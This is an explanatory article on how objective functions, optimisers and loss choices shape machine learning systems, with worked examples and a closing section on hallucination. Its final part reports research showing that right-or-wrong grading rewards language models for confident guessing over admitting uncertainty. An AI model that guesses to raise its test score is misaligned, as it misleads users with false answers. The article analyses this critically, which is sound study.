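# How objective functions shape machine learning systems, and what would follow from making human happiness the objective

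## What is an objective function, and what else is chosen when a learning system is built?

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible state of a learning system a single number, which training then raises or lowers. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind image recognition, recommendation feeds and chatbots, relies on such formulas because nobody writes out the behaviour of these systems by hand. Engineers choose a quantity to optimise, a structure with many adjustable numbers and a procedure for adjusting them, which a computer then carries out. The quantity is usually modest, such as the average error of a forecast, but the mathematics doesn't require it to be. A government or a company could in principle choose the happiness of a whole population. The result would depend partly on how much of the system's behaviour the objective determines.

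### From rules to search

An ordinary program is a set of rules that somebody thought of. A programmer who wants to estimate house prices might ask a valuer how she does it, then write a program that starts from 50,000 euros, adds 3,000 for every square metre and subtracts 1,000 for every year of age. Somebody chose each of those numbers, so if the estimates turn out badly, the programmer can go back to the valuer and argue about the 3,000.

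A machine learning program has blanks where those numbers stood. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through the same problem in this form:

price = w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b

This formula is a very small model. Its blanks, w₁, w₂ and b, are its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Parameters that multiply an input are also called weights. Filling in the blanks requires training data, which here is a record of past sales. Each sale is an example, the house's area and age are its features, and the sale price is its label.

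One also needs a loss function to tell a good filling of the blanks from a bad one. The textbook uses the squared error, which is the difference between the estimate and the real price, squared and then halved (the halving only simplifies the algebra). An error of 3 therefore gives nine times the loss of an error of 1, and an estimate that is too high gives the same loss as one that is too low by the same amount. As an example, we can compare two fillings on three invented sales, with prices in thousands of euros. Both fillings have w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and they differ only in b.

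| House | Sold for | Estimate, b = 50 | Estimate, b = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m², 20 years old | 350 | 330 | 340 |
| 80 m², 10 years old | 280 | 280 | 290 |
| 150 m², 50 years old | 440 | 450 | 460 |
| Average loss | | 83.3 | 100 |

So b = 50 is the better choice, even though its error on the first house is twice as large. The objective function here is the average loss as a function of w₁, w₂ and b, and learning means finding the values that make it smallest. The idea predates computers. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 to calculate the orbits of comets. For a formula this simple, algebra gives the best values directly. Large models have no such solution, so training adjusts their parameters a little at a time, using a procedure called gradient descent.

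The data are as much a part of the objective as the formula for the error. *Linear Regression* has a nice demonstration of this. Its code places twenty points exactly on a line with slope 2, changes one label from 12 to 10,000, as a typing mistake might, and fits a line through the origin again. Under squared error the slope jumps from 2.00 to 22.88. (Under absolute error, which does not square the misses, it stays at 2.00.)

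For some tasks, nobody can supply the right answers. Software that sets the asking price of an unsold house every week, for example, is never told the correct price, but a sale brings in money and each week of waiting costs something. A number of this kind, given for an action or an outcome, is called a reward, and the objective is to make the total reward large over time. Mathematically, this differs little from minimising a loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats loss and reward as the same kind of thing, since putting a minus sign in front of a reward turns it into a quantity to minimise.

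### The learning problem in general

Most of machine learning fits one pattern, of which the house formula is a small case:

minimise over θ:  (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + λ Ω(θ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example i (the area and age of one house) and yᵢ for its label (the price). The letter θ stands for all the parameters, of which the house formula has three and a large language model has billions. The expression f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output for that example with parameters θ, and ℓ converts the gap between output and label into a loss. The sum Σ adds up the losses of all n examples, and dividing by n gives the average loss.

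In the remaining part, λ Ω(θ), Ω is the regulariser, a penalty on complicated models that does not depend on any particular house, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much the penalty counts. Maier and colleagues use a slightly more general version, in which an "experience term" replaces the average loss and can contain a prediction error or a reward. Their version simplifies the "Standard Equation", a single formula meant to cover all of machine learning, from *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (2021).

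*Weight Decay*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses two thermometers side by side to explain why training penalises complication even though the aim is to fit the data. The same reasoning applies to houses. Suppose two surveyors measure the same floor and the model takes both figures as features. If a square metre is worth 2,000 euros, weights of 1 and 1 (in thousands) turn two readings of 100 into an estimate of 200,000 euros. Weights of 501 and −499 also add up to 2, so they give the same estimate. But if the first surveyor reads 100.1 instead, the estimate rises by 100 euros with the first pair of weights and by 50,100 with the second. Training without a penalty can still produce the second pair if, in a small sample, the slight disagreements between the surveyors happen to match random variation in the prices. Those weights then slightly reduce the average loss on the sample but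 give a very inaccurate estimate for the next house.

The usual remedy is to let Ω be the sum of the squared weights. This is 2 for the sensible pair and 500,002 for the wild pair, so even a small λ outweighs the wild pair's slightly better fit. Choosing λ takes judgement and testing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a tutorial, explains that a very large λ selects the simplest model even when it fits the data poorly, while a very small λ gives the penalty almost no effect. It recommends letting λ shrink towards zero as the data grow, though not too quickly.

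A more principled argument for the penalty starts from the fact that nobody needs estimates for houses whose prices are already on record. The error that matters is the error on new cases, which training cannot measure. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers when the error on a sample is a good guide to the "true risk", the chance of a mistake on a new case. He deals only with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an underwater camera is looking at a seabass. If the set of candidate formulas is rich enough to match any labelling of the sample, a perfect fit is no evidence of low true risk, because some formula was bound to fit. If the set is simple enough and there is enough data, then with high probability the sample error is close to the true risk for all the candidates at once. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee and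 argues that anyone who wants it has to give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. The main attraction of this argument is that it doesn't assume the world is simple. However, it requires new cases to come from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't help a model that learned from village houses and then has to value city flats.

### What designers specify

The equation doesn't specify how to reach the minimum. The learning rule does, so designers have three components to specify: the objective function, the architecture and the learning rule. This division is common among researchers who compare artificial networks with brains. According to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), neuroscientists have studied in detail how neural circuits carry out computations, whereas machine learning researchers tend to avoid designing the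 computation precisely and rely on brute-force optimisation of a cost function (another name for a loss), often from a simple and fairly uniform starting structure. The paper also notes that structured architectures, with dedicated parts for attention and memory, were starting to be used.

The architecture is the fixed layout of a model, which determines which parts can pass information to which others. In the house formula, it is the decision to give area and age one weight each and add the results. The formula has no place where area and age could affect each other, so an extra square metre adds the same amount to the estimate for a new house as for an old one. No choice of loss will make the model learn that buyers pay more for space in new buildings.

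The learning rule is the procedure that changes the parameters based on the score. In today's neural networks (models made of many layers of simple units joined by weights), it is an optimiser such as Adam. For the house formula, the choice of rule hardly matters, since there is normally one best setting and any sound method will find it. But *Linear Regression* points out that when a model has more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings share the lowest loss. Which of these the model ends up with then depends on other things, including the learning rule.

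*Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper that uses deep networks to examine altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth dimension of design. The earlier example of the mistyped label makes this addition hard to dispute. The designer also chooses the features, the value of λ and the size of the optimiser's steps. The three-part division is useful mainly because its parts, unlike the data, are short enough to write down.

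### The short code and the long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from that difference in length in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. A programmer can define, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording teach this code to students, who understand it. The trained network, however, consists of millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like on them, but Lillicrap and Kording observe that nobody they know of feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

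Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is based on compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for the board game Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books, and a network that plays Go well has to store much of the game's complexity in its weights. The same is true of recognising objects. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns and children, and include a red one in a famous song. These facts can't be derived from a principle, so a network has to learn them from data and store them in its weights. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had mostly stalled at around 100,000 parameters, still far more than anyone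 can take in.

Knowing the architecture, loss and learning rule is also more useful for changing a system than having its trained weights, because it lets someone build variants. The weights alone are useful for little beyond the task the system already performs. Lillicrap and Kording qualify these claims by allowing that researchers may one day find an intermediate language in which trained networks make sense, and that it may eventually be possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet.

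The recipes have stayed short. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. It includes the data set, the architecture, the Adam optimiser and the training loop. Everything else, he writes, "is just efficiency". Julio's *Demystifying AI* dates the file to 12 February 2026. But understanding how a network came about is different from knowing what it will do. A person could memorise Karpathy's 200 lines without knowing how the network will complete a given sentence. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that the data, where most of the information comes from, cannot be communicated compactly.

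### Two readings of "defined by its objective"

People often say that a learning system is defined by its objective, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

On the weak reading, the objective is designers' main means of controlling the system. They cannot set millions of weights by hand, but they can change a line of code that defines what counts as an error, and training will then produce a different system. This is an engineering claim about where effort has the most effect. It leaves open what the finished system does, which may still surprise its designers. Lillicrap and Kording come close to this view, although they list the architecture and the learning rule alongside the loss without ranking them.

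On the strong reading, the trained system pursues the objective. Maier and colleagues call one precise version of this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which holds that training produces a model that no other function could beat on the objective, measured over all the cases the model will actually meet. For the house model, this would mean that no formula of any kind, with any number of parameters, has a lower average loss on the houses still to be valued. They dispute the assumption, largely because of what trained systems do in conditions that training did not cover.

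With rewards, the strong reading is usually that a trained agent has the goal of maximising its total reward. Maier and colleagues trace this description to a standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Having a goal means more than scoring well on an objective. A formula for house prices can have the lowest possible loss without aiming at anything, but software with the goal of a high sale price would presumably look for new ways to get one when the old ways stopped working.

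Suppose designers choose measured happiness as the reward for a system that acts on a whole society. The weak reading implies that this choice would shape the system more than any other single decision they make. The strong reading adds that the finished system would work to maximize the population's measured happiness.

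## How does repeated small correction turn a loss into behaviour?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent or a close variant. The computer changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose there is a single parameter, w, and the loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Training starts from w = 0. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the current value of w, is 2(w − 3). At w = 0 it is −6, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size (also called the learning rate), here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w.

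| Steps taken | w | Loss | Gradient | Next change to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 | +0.384 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 2.36 | −3.07 | +0.307 |

Every step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the steps get smaller as w gets closer, and after 20 of them w is about 2.97. The calculation uses only the slope at the current point, not the location of the minimum. But it fails if the step size is too large. With a step size of 1, w would jump back and forth between 0 and 6 forever, and with anything larger each jump would end further from 3 than the one before.

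### A correction for every parameter

Training a network with a billion parameters requires a billion slopes at every step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to find them all in a single pass backwards through the network. Finding them by changing each parameter slightly and running the model again would take a billion runs.

Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then the result by b. With input 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the output is 2 too low, and under the halved squared error from the house example, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −2. The slope for b is this −2 times the intermediate value, 6, which gives −12. The slope for a is the same −2 multiplied back through b (−2 × 0.5 = −1) and then by the input, which gives −2. Gradient descent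 therefore raises b by six times as much as a.

Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved. The slopes don't add up to the error, though people often describe them as each parameter's share of it. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that training moves all the parameters at once, so it tends to overshoot. In the tiny network, raising a to 5 would correct the output, and so would raising b to 0.83, but making both changes gives an output of 8.3. Small steps limit this overshoot.

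Computing the exact gradient would require running the model on every training example before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is rough but right on average, and many rough steps usually reduce the loss more than a few exact ones for the same computing time.

It is less clear whether the randomness also improves the result. Pascanu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks did better on new cases after training with random batches. One explanation is that the noise keeps training out of narrow minima, where a slight change in the parameters raises the loss sharply. But Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this on image and language data and found that when training passes over the data only once, small batches have no such advantage and their only benefit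 is that each step takes less computation.

### Learning from rewards

None of this works directly for the software that prices an unsold house, which has only rewards to learn from, but it can try something and see what happens. The basic reinforcement-learning update, which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Do We Need Adam?*, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected:

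change in θ = step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of log(probability of the action taken)

The baseline is a reference level, such as the average reward in similar situations. Suppose the software either cuts the price or holds it each week, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of a cut through the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and the slope of the log-probability of a cut is 0.5. The software cuts the price, the house sells, and the reward is 4, against a baseline of 2. With a step size of 0.1, θ increases by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises the probability of a cut in similar weeks from 50% to 52.5%. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to 47.5%.

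The reward enters this update only as a number that multiplies a slope, so the update works the same way whether the reward is money, a game score or somebody's answer to a question about how satisfied they are with their life. A designer who wanted to maximise measured happiness would therefore not need a formula connecting happiness to the parameters.

Rewards carry little information. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a language model learning to imitate a text gets a correction for every token (a word or part of a word), whereas one reward for a whole answer supplies roughly the same small amount of information however long the answer is. The training data also come from the system's own current behaviour, so training cannot reinforce an action that the system never tries.

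### Why designers train a substitute

Gradient descent needs a loss with a useful slope, and many measures that people care about don't have one. One example is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A tiny change to one parameter usually changes none of the answers, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. At the rare points where an answer does change, accuracy jumps and its slope is undefined.

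Engineers therefore train a smooth substitute. For classification and language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If training raises that probability from 40% to 45% on a yes-or-no question, the model still answers wrongly and its accuracy stays the same, but its cross-entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.80. The small improvement counts, and further steps can build on it. (Reinforcement learning can use accuracy as a reward, because only the probabilities of the actions have to be smooth, but it learns from a sparser signal.)

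A model can score better than another on the substitute, cross-entropy, but worse on the original measure, accuracy. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of three yes-or-no questions, and another gives it 99%, 99% and 49%. The cautious model gets all three right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. The confident model gets one wrong but averages only 0.24, so training on cross-entropy would favour it.

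Something similar happens with real language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay, a pull towards small weights, during pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text). A lower loss usually went with better performance on later tasks, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always produce the best model. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser for a model with 3 billion parameters, reached the same pretraining loss as before and reported accuracy gains of up to 15.0% on complex reasoning tasks.

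### Two perfect fits

A small example shows how the learning rule determines which of many equally good settings a model ends up with. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with weights (0, 0), and has a single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and all of them have zero loss.

In gradient descent, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁ because w₂'s feature is twice as large, so w₂ moves twice as far at each step. Under the halved squared error with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), approaching (1, 2).

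Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. The two weights stay equal and reach (5/3, 5/3). The steps have to shrink towards zero, or the weights end up jumping back and forth across the solution.

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0), the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the model trained with sign gradient descent predicts 1.67. Neither the training example nor the loss gives a reason to prefer one answer over the other.

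Each method consistently favours certain solutions, a tendency called its implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if gradient descent from zero reaches a perfect fit on problems of this kind, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The sum is 5 for (1, 2) and about 5.56 for (5/3, 5/3). Adding a small penalty λ on squared weights and letting λ shrink to zero leads to the same solution, so the learning rule here has the effect of a regulariser even though the objective doesn't include one. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that sign gradient descent instead makes the largest weight as small as possible. The solution also depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), gradient descent goes to (4.2, 0.4) and predicts 4.2 for the new input.

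Qu and colleagues use sign gradient descent as a simplified version of Adam, long the default optimiser for large language models. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's slope and another of the squared slope, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose slope is consistently small therefore moves about as far as one whose slope is consistently large. The proofs for two weights don't apply directly to deep networks, but *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends related results on classification to a broad class of them.

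### Do optimisers change what networks learn?

Pascanu and colleagues argue that optimisers affect what a network learns, and that researchers have concentrated too much on speed. The architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser further limits which of these training can reach. They contrast neural networks with convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and, they say, the optimiser affects only the speed. This is true when the loss has a single lowest point. The loss in the worked example is also convex, but its lowest points form a line, so the optimiser still affects which of them training reaches.

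In their main experiments, Pascanu and colleagues studied forgetting by training small networks on three tasks in succession. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. Every optimiser started from the same parameters and had its own tuned settings. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how changing one weight affects the slopes of others, ended with better average accuracy over the three tasks than SGD or AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay). They attribute this to less forgetting.

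In another test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, but with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. The optimiser had a large effect on whether the network stayed accurate on earlier digits, even though the loss at each stage covered only the current ones.

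One proposed optimiser produces sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and engineers can delete them. It multiplies each update by a power of the weight's own size, so small weights barely move unless the loss cannot fall any other way. This slows training, so it would not suit a researcher interested only in speed.

These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments. They accept the objection that a designer could get the same effects by rewriting the model's formula, but reply that some properties may be easier to obtain through the optimiser, especially when a company starts from a large pretrained model and can't change its architecture. They also respond to the objection that designers should let the data decide rather than build in preferences by hand. They argue that every learning procedure already has some bias, so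 designers might as well understand it and choose it deliberately.

Forgetting involves a loss that changes over time, but two optimisers can produce different behaviour even when the loss stays the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update about equally strong in all its independent directions. In the paper's toy task, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network had to convert them for seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. Both optimisers fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also handled the other 35. The network trained with Muon had memorised the training pairings instead of learning the common rule.

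SGD isn't better in general, because the results also depend on the data. In another experiment, images of digits contained an extra pixel that revealed the label during training but was missing from the test images. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

### Equal errors in financial forecasts

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a practical task. They forecast the next day's volatility (how much a share price moves) for companies in the S&P 500, using data from 2000 to 2024. They combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each of the twelve combinations 13 times, and tested the resulting models on 564,795 observations held out from training.

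The errors were very close. Of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference. That isn't proof of equality, so Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore. With a tolerance of just under 1% of the typical error score, 31 of the 66 comparisons passed. (A simple linear formula had a lower error than all the networks.)

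Each architecture was trained again from three shared starting points, with the same data in the same order for every optimiser, to test whether the networks were nevertheless making different forecasts. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from two optimisers differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either one. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The forecasts differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

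Such differences can be expensive. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose portfolios of shares. Before trading costs, two networks with the same simple architecture gave nearly the same return for the risk taken, but one traded 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The calculation included training data, so it doesn't estimate future profits. Each combination also had its own learning rate and weight decay, so the study compares tuned optimiser settings rather than update rules in isolation. An investor could not have predicted the extra trading from the error scores. Similarly, two systems with equal scores for measured happiness could make different decisions about people's lives.

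### Where the optimiser matters little

Volatility is hard to predict, so many different forecasts can be equally good. On other problems, the choice of optimiser can matter much less. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked networks' predictions during training and found that they stayed within the same narrow set of possibilities across different architectures, optimisers and regularisers. The optimiser may still affect where in that set a network ends up.

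Some apparent effects of the optimiser are also just differences in training speed. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps, and most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared. The effect of how strongly Adam rescales each parameter's slope remained. Gains in speed can also be smaller than claimed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) carefully tuned ten optimisers for language models and found that the matrix-based ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

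In another case, Mukherjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and coding problems with automatically checked answers. Plain SGD generally matched or beat AdamW. On the mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0 with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW when it could write long answers. But AdamW changed roughly a tenth of the parameters, while SGD changed less than half a percent.

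Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of data. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining harms the model's performance. Qu and colleagues found that it did. Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, scored 61.7% on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on a broad mixture of tasks, and it scored higher on the same test with Muon (52.3%) than with Adam (50.4%).

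The difference in fine-tuning data may explain the disagreement, since Qu and colleagues used only mathematics problems for that result. Poor tuning is less likely, because both groups searched for a good learning rate for each optimiser. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, using different mixtures of AdamW and Muon at each stage. They found little evidence that matching the optimisers improved final test scores, though matching did reduce how much the models forgot of their original training text.

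## How much does changing the loss change what is learned?

Changing the loss changes which model counts as best. How much this matters depends mostly on how uncertain the outcome is, because losses differ in how they weigh one possible error against another. Changing the optimiser can also lead to a different model, even when the loss stays the same.

Suppose five similar houses took 1, 1, 4, 5 and 14 weeks to sell, and a model has to predict a single number of weeks for the next similar house. The table shows the total loss on the five sales for four possible predictions, with the lowest total in each row in bold.

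| Loss | Predict 1 | Predict 4 | Predict 5 | Predict 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 194 | 119 | **114** | 519 |
| Absolute error | 20 | **17** | 18 | 45 |
| All-or-nothing (1 for any miss) | **3** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error, with underestimates counting nine times | 180 | 105 | 90 | **45** |

Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean. For a prediction c, the total loss is the sum of (x − c)², where x is each of the five times. The slope of this loss with respect to c is −2 times the sum of the errors x − c. The times add up to 25, so the slope is −2(25 − 5c), which is zero at c = 5. For n outcomes, the slope is zero when n × c equals their sum, so c is their mean.

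Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, the middle value. Raising the prediction slightly increases the error for every house that sold sooner than predicted and reduces it by the same amount for every house that sold later. At a prediction of 3, two houses sold sooner and three sold later, so raising it lowers the total error. At 4.5, three sold sooner and two later, so lowering it reduces the total. The total is lowest at 4. If the slowest house had taken 140 weeks, the median would still be 4, but the mean would be 30.2. This is why, in the earlier example, one mistyped label threw off the line fitted with squared error but not the one fitted with absolute error.

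All-or-nothing error counts every miss equally, however large, so the best prediction is the most common value, 1 week. The loss in the last row might suit a seller who has to pay for an expensive loan until the sale goes through. Starting from a prediction of 10 weeks, adding a week adds 1 to the total loss for each of the four faster houses and removes 9 for the slow one, so the total keeps falling until the prediction reaches 14 weeks. With many sales, the best prediction under this loss is the time within which 90% of houses sell, because the increases and decreases balance when nine times as many houses sell sooner as later.

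If all five houses had taken 4 weeks to sell, every one of these losses would have given 4. Likewise, when a model uses the area and age of each house, the choice of loss matters most for the kinds of house whose selling times vary widely and unevenly. A flexible enough model trained on squared error predicts the average selling time for houses of each area and age.

Predictions of life satisfaction would raise the same problem. If eight people in a group would answer 8 out of 10 and two would answer 1, squared error leads to a prediction of 6.6, an answer nobody in the group would give. Absolute error leads to 8, the same prediction it would produce if the two unhappy people were left out.

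### Losses that reward honest probabilities

A model can give probabilities instead of a single number. Language models do this for every token, and they learn to by minimising cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss described earlier.

Suppose 70% of houses of a certain kind sell within a month, and a model reports a probability q that the next one will. Its expected cross-entropy is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.7, so the model minimizes this expected loss by reporting the true frequency. The next table compares cross-entropy with two other losses, which measure the distance between q and the outcome, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0.

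| Reported probability | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | **0.61** | 0.76 | infinite |
| Squared error | 0.25 | **0.21** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | **0.30** |

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. Cross-entropy is proper, and so is squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score. Absolute error is not, because when the true probability is 70%, a model gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. As with the selling times, absolute error favors the median, and in a list of ones and zeros that is 70% ones, the median is 1 while the mean is 0.7.

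Replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score leaves the ideal answer unchanged, but the two penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier score for one forecast can't exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

A model is calibrated if its 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A model can be calibrated with little information. If 70% of houses sell, a model that forecasts 70% for every house is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, whereas one that correctly forecasts 0% or 100% for each house scores 0.

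### Why honest probabilities can produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

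Cross-entropy helps to explain why. Biographies and obituaries often give a date of birth, so a model that predicts text well must put a high probability on some date following words like "was born on". If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can do no better than spread that probability over the 365 days of the year. Those probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty, but to write the sentence the model has to produce one date, which is almost certainly wrong.

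Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. A calibrated model writes false statements at least about twice as often as it would sort statements in this set wrongly. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that make errors easy to sort out. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when they are missing from the training text, sorting is little better than guessing and nearly every date the model writes is wrong.

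"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also derives a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be something new. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The loss is the same for capitals and birthdays, so the difference in errors comes from the data.

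The argument depends on calibration, which cross-entropy encourages. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, multiplying all of those probabilities by some constant would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so, which fits this account.

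The theory has limits. The proofs assume training text without errors, though errors in real text should only make matters worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from what can occur in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The rule about facts seen once also doesn't easily explain the invented references to books and articles that language models are known for, since publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store lists of publications.

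The theory also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would predict text very poorly, so pretraining on cross-entropy would not produce it.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

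Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer scores 1 point. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, so the model should guess. It should guess even if its chance of being right is only 1%. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the model should answer "I don't know".

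The penalty can be set to produce any threshold. With a chance p of being right and a penalty L for an error, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, L/(1 + L) has to equal t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining 0.75 and an error 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

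Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Kalai and colleagues also describe two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses instead. The model that guesses scores higher on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong.

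OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show scores calculated from these results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

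The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than the newer one on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If each error is penalized by 1 point, o4-mini scores far below the newer model, and both would have done better to answer nothing. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so this comparison illustrates the grading problem but does not measure its effect on training.

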